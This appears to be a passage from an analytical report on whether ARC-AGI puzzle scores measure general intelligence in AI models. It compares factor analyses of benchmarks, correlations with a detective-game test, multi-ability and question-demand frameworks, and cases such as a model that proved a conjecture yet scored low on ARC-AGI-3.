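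For novel puzzles, this distinction matters more than the size of the general factor. If a developer raises a model's ARC-AGI score by training it on imitation puzzles, the model should also get better at other unfamiliar tasks in a deep world, but only at the puzzles in a contingent one. A correlation between ARC-AGI and other benchmarks doesn't show which world is real. Researchers could find out by training otherwise identical models with and without extra puzzles and comparing them on unrelated tasks.

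The table compares the five analyses:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% of variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 66% of variation |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 72% of shared variation, or 41% with a curve |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of variation, or 77% without the time trend |
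| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half of variation |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the methods differ, but the highest figure comes from the narrowest set of tests, as one would expect if using a few similar benchmarks makes the factor look more general than it is. The two largest samples come from the same public leaderboard, so they are not independent. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from that leaderboard and warn that such scores contain substantial measurement noise. This makes it unclear when a difference in ranking reflects a real difference in capability.

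The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The paper's interpretation is that models are becoming more specialized. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

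### Comparisons that include ARC-AGI scores

None of the first four analyses in the table included ARC-AGI. The "ARC" in some older benchmark lists is usually the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compared ARC-AGI scores with success at a very different task, adapted from a detective board game. The player reads a case, visits locations one at a time to collect clues, and answers questions in ordinary prose. The publisher does not distribute the cases online, so models are unlikely to have seen them. The test had 37 questions across eleven cases, and the scoring rewarded correct answers early in a case as well as at the end. Five computer science students averaged 1.43 points out of 3, and the best of them scored 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 and GPT-5 scored 2.10.

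Detective scores correlated 0.73 with ARC-AGI-1 scores, 0.70 with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's preferences between answers, and 0.65 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. Solving a murder from written clues is very different from transforming colored grids, so the correlation with ARC-AGI-1 is some of the best available evidence that its scores go with something broader than skill at grid puzzles. Leelawat and Griffin call the overlap partial.

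The correlation of 0.73 between ARC-AGI-1 and the detective game is weak evidence that the puzzles have any special connection with reasoning. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was nearly as high, and the sample was small. Even if all two dozen models in the study had ARC-AGI-1 scores, a correlation of 0.73 would be compatible with true values from about 0.45 to 0.9. The models also ranged from small, old ones to 2025's leading models, so they would probably have ranked similarly on almost any test. The correlation is ordinary by the standard of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, which had a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones.

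Individual models can also depart from the pattern. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did much better than GPT-4 on enlarged matrix puzzles, but it scored only 0.62 on the detective cases. The weakest student scored 0.89, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 1.10. Skill at working out abstract rules may not help a model much if it cannot also keep track of a long story and apply everyday knowledge to it.

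Comparing models with similar release dates and training budgets would be more informative, because it would remove much of the effect of general progress. But few developers publish their budgets, and correlations within a narrow group of models are less precise. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. ARC-AGI was meant to be unusual, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data. The benchmarks available for comparison are also not a fair sample of tasks, because people pay most attention to tests that the top models fail.

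### Ten abilities instead of one puzzle

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten equally weighted abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Novel puzzles mainly test one of these, reasoning on the spot.

The main objection to the list of abilities is that it describes people and may not fit language models. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarizes how test scores vary among people, and Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to fit four of its categories to language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that researchers cannot transfer the theory to models without distorting it. For example, reading ability and general knowledge are distinct but closely related in people, while in a model either might depend on abilities that psychologists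 have no name for.

This objection is less damaging than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI can do what a well-educated adult can do, and a list of human abilities is a reasonable checklist for that, however the abilities are organized inside the AI. The objection matters more when someone uses a few tests to represent a whole ability. A child who can repeat eight digits probably has good working memory in other situations, because people's scores on different memory tasks tend to go together. A model may be able to repeat the digits only because they are still in its input, so the same result may not show that its working memory is good in other situations.

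Adding up the ten scores can also hide a gap in a model's abilities, so the separate scores are more useful than their sum. A model that was perfect at everything except storing long-term memories would get 90 percent, but could not learn a job over several weeks as a new employee does.

Chollet's objection to measuring skill also applies to a test of ten abilities, since a developer could still train a model for each one separately. This would take more work than training for one ability. The objection matters if general intelligence means efficient learning, but not if it means breadth.

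### Rating what each question demands

In the ADeLe method, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model grades each question on 18 scales for what it demands, such as abstraction or knowledge of a subject. The researchers then estimate a tested model's ability on each scale from how often it succeeds as that demand increases. They illustrated the method with 15 models and 63 tasks.

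The tile puzzle from the beginning of this report would rate low for knowledge and fairly low for abstraction, while a long legal case with an unfamiliar principle would rate high for both. A model with strong abstraction but little legal knowledge should solve the puzzle and fail the case, and the profile shows why, unlike a correlation between two benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict success on individual questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks they had left out when building the predictor. This worked better than methods that learn directly from a question's text, especially on the new tasks.

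Using a model's puzzle scores to predict its results on other tasks is a stronger test than a factor analysis, because the predictions can fail, while a factor analysis only describes scores that researchers already have. If a model's ability level, estimated from grid puzzles, predicted which legal or medical questions it would answer correctly, that would be good evidence that the puzzles measure something general.

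Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors, with one finding three and another finding one. This may reflect the choice of tests more than the models. Factor analysis works only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, and the *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to put together such a set of tests for people. AI may need a different set, just as children and adults take different tests.

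The language model that rates questions for ADeLe may misjudge what makes them hard for other models, for instance by rating a picture puzzle as easy because people find it easy. The profile will also miss any demand that the 18 chosen scales leave out. The new tasks come from existing benchmarks, which developers may have prepared for, so good predictions on these tasks do not guarantee good predictions for work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

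### Whether ARC-AGI-1 picked out reasoning models

ARC Prize bases a different argument on timing. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark of its time to pinpoint when leading models acquired fluid reasoning. Larger training runs had raised scores on other benchmarks, but ARC-AGI-1 scores hardly rose until OpenAI's reasoning models appeared. The paper links this advance to the commercial success of coding agents over the following year.

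A benchmark whose scores rise steadily with those on every other benchmark cannot show that a new kind of ability has appeared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses five ordinary benchmarks to place models on a scale from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o scores 86, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scores 100. Scores therefore rose 28 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 14 points in the next four months. Progress sped up, but the change is much less striking than the jump on ARC-AGI-1 from 5 percent for GPT-4o to 75.7 percent for o3-preview. The comparison favors ARC-AGI-1 somewhat, since o3-preview was later and stronger than o1-preview and the ordinary benchmarks had less room left for improvement.

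Later tests suggest the change was real. Leelawat and Griffin found that models solving detective cases rose from the bottom quarter of the human range to about the top 5 percent during nine months of 2025. They attribute about half of the improvement to steady progress and the rest to a jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. Training on ARC puzzles is unlikely to explain that jump, because the detective cases have no grids.

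However, this is one event, and ARC Prize described its significance afterwards. A large ensemble of contest programs could score about as well as a reasoning model without being useful for anything else, so the jump was informative only because observers knew that o3-preview was a general model. In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, Chollet said that passing the test "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

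Every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, although coding agents had achieved broad commercial success, according to the paper that introduced the benchmark. Someone who judged those models by the new benchmark alone would have greatly underestimated them. If ARC scores had general predictive power, the new version should have continued to track what models could do. The ARC tests may be good at detecting a particular missing ability but poor at showing how much a system can accomplish without it.

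### An open conjecture and a score of 7.8 percent

The clearest mismatch involves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a result mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network of points joined by lines stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. Yet Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, whose games many members of the public can finish in a few minutes.

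The test setup explains some of this, but even with better memory settings Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. We would be surprised if a person who had settled a famous conjecture did worse than average at working out simple games. The gap between these two abilities was much larger in Sol than we would expect in a person, so its low puzzle score did not imply weak reasoning in general.

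ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions, because models are trained on a great deal of it and a proof can be checked step by step. The games supply no background knowledge and don't state the goal. This would explain how Sol could produce its proof and still get a low score, and it would mean that ARC-AGI-3 measures what models can do without those two advantages.

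The explanation is plausible, but it limits what the score can predict. A test designed to exclude written knowledge may be a poor guide to success in fields that have plenty of it, and much valuable work takes place in those fields. The proof also shows that a model can produce something new to everyone, including its developers, while doing badly on a test of adapting to novelty. Chollet's stricter standard required that kind of generalization, although a proof doesn't show how much training the model needed to find it.

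Sol did well at some other games. OpenAI cites its success in a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the cards have text on them and the game has a well-known predecessor, so Sol could still use what it had read. OpenAI also chose to report this single success, which doesn't show how often Sol succeeds. A useful follow-up would test both models and people on the same unfamiliar game, with and without written explanations. If the text sharply improved the models' scores but not people's, the models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3 would mainly reflect how much they depend on language and prior knowledge when they learn.
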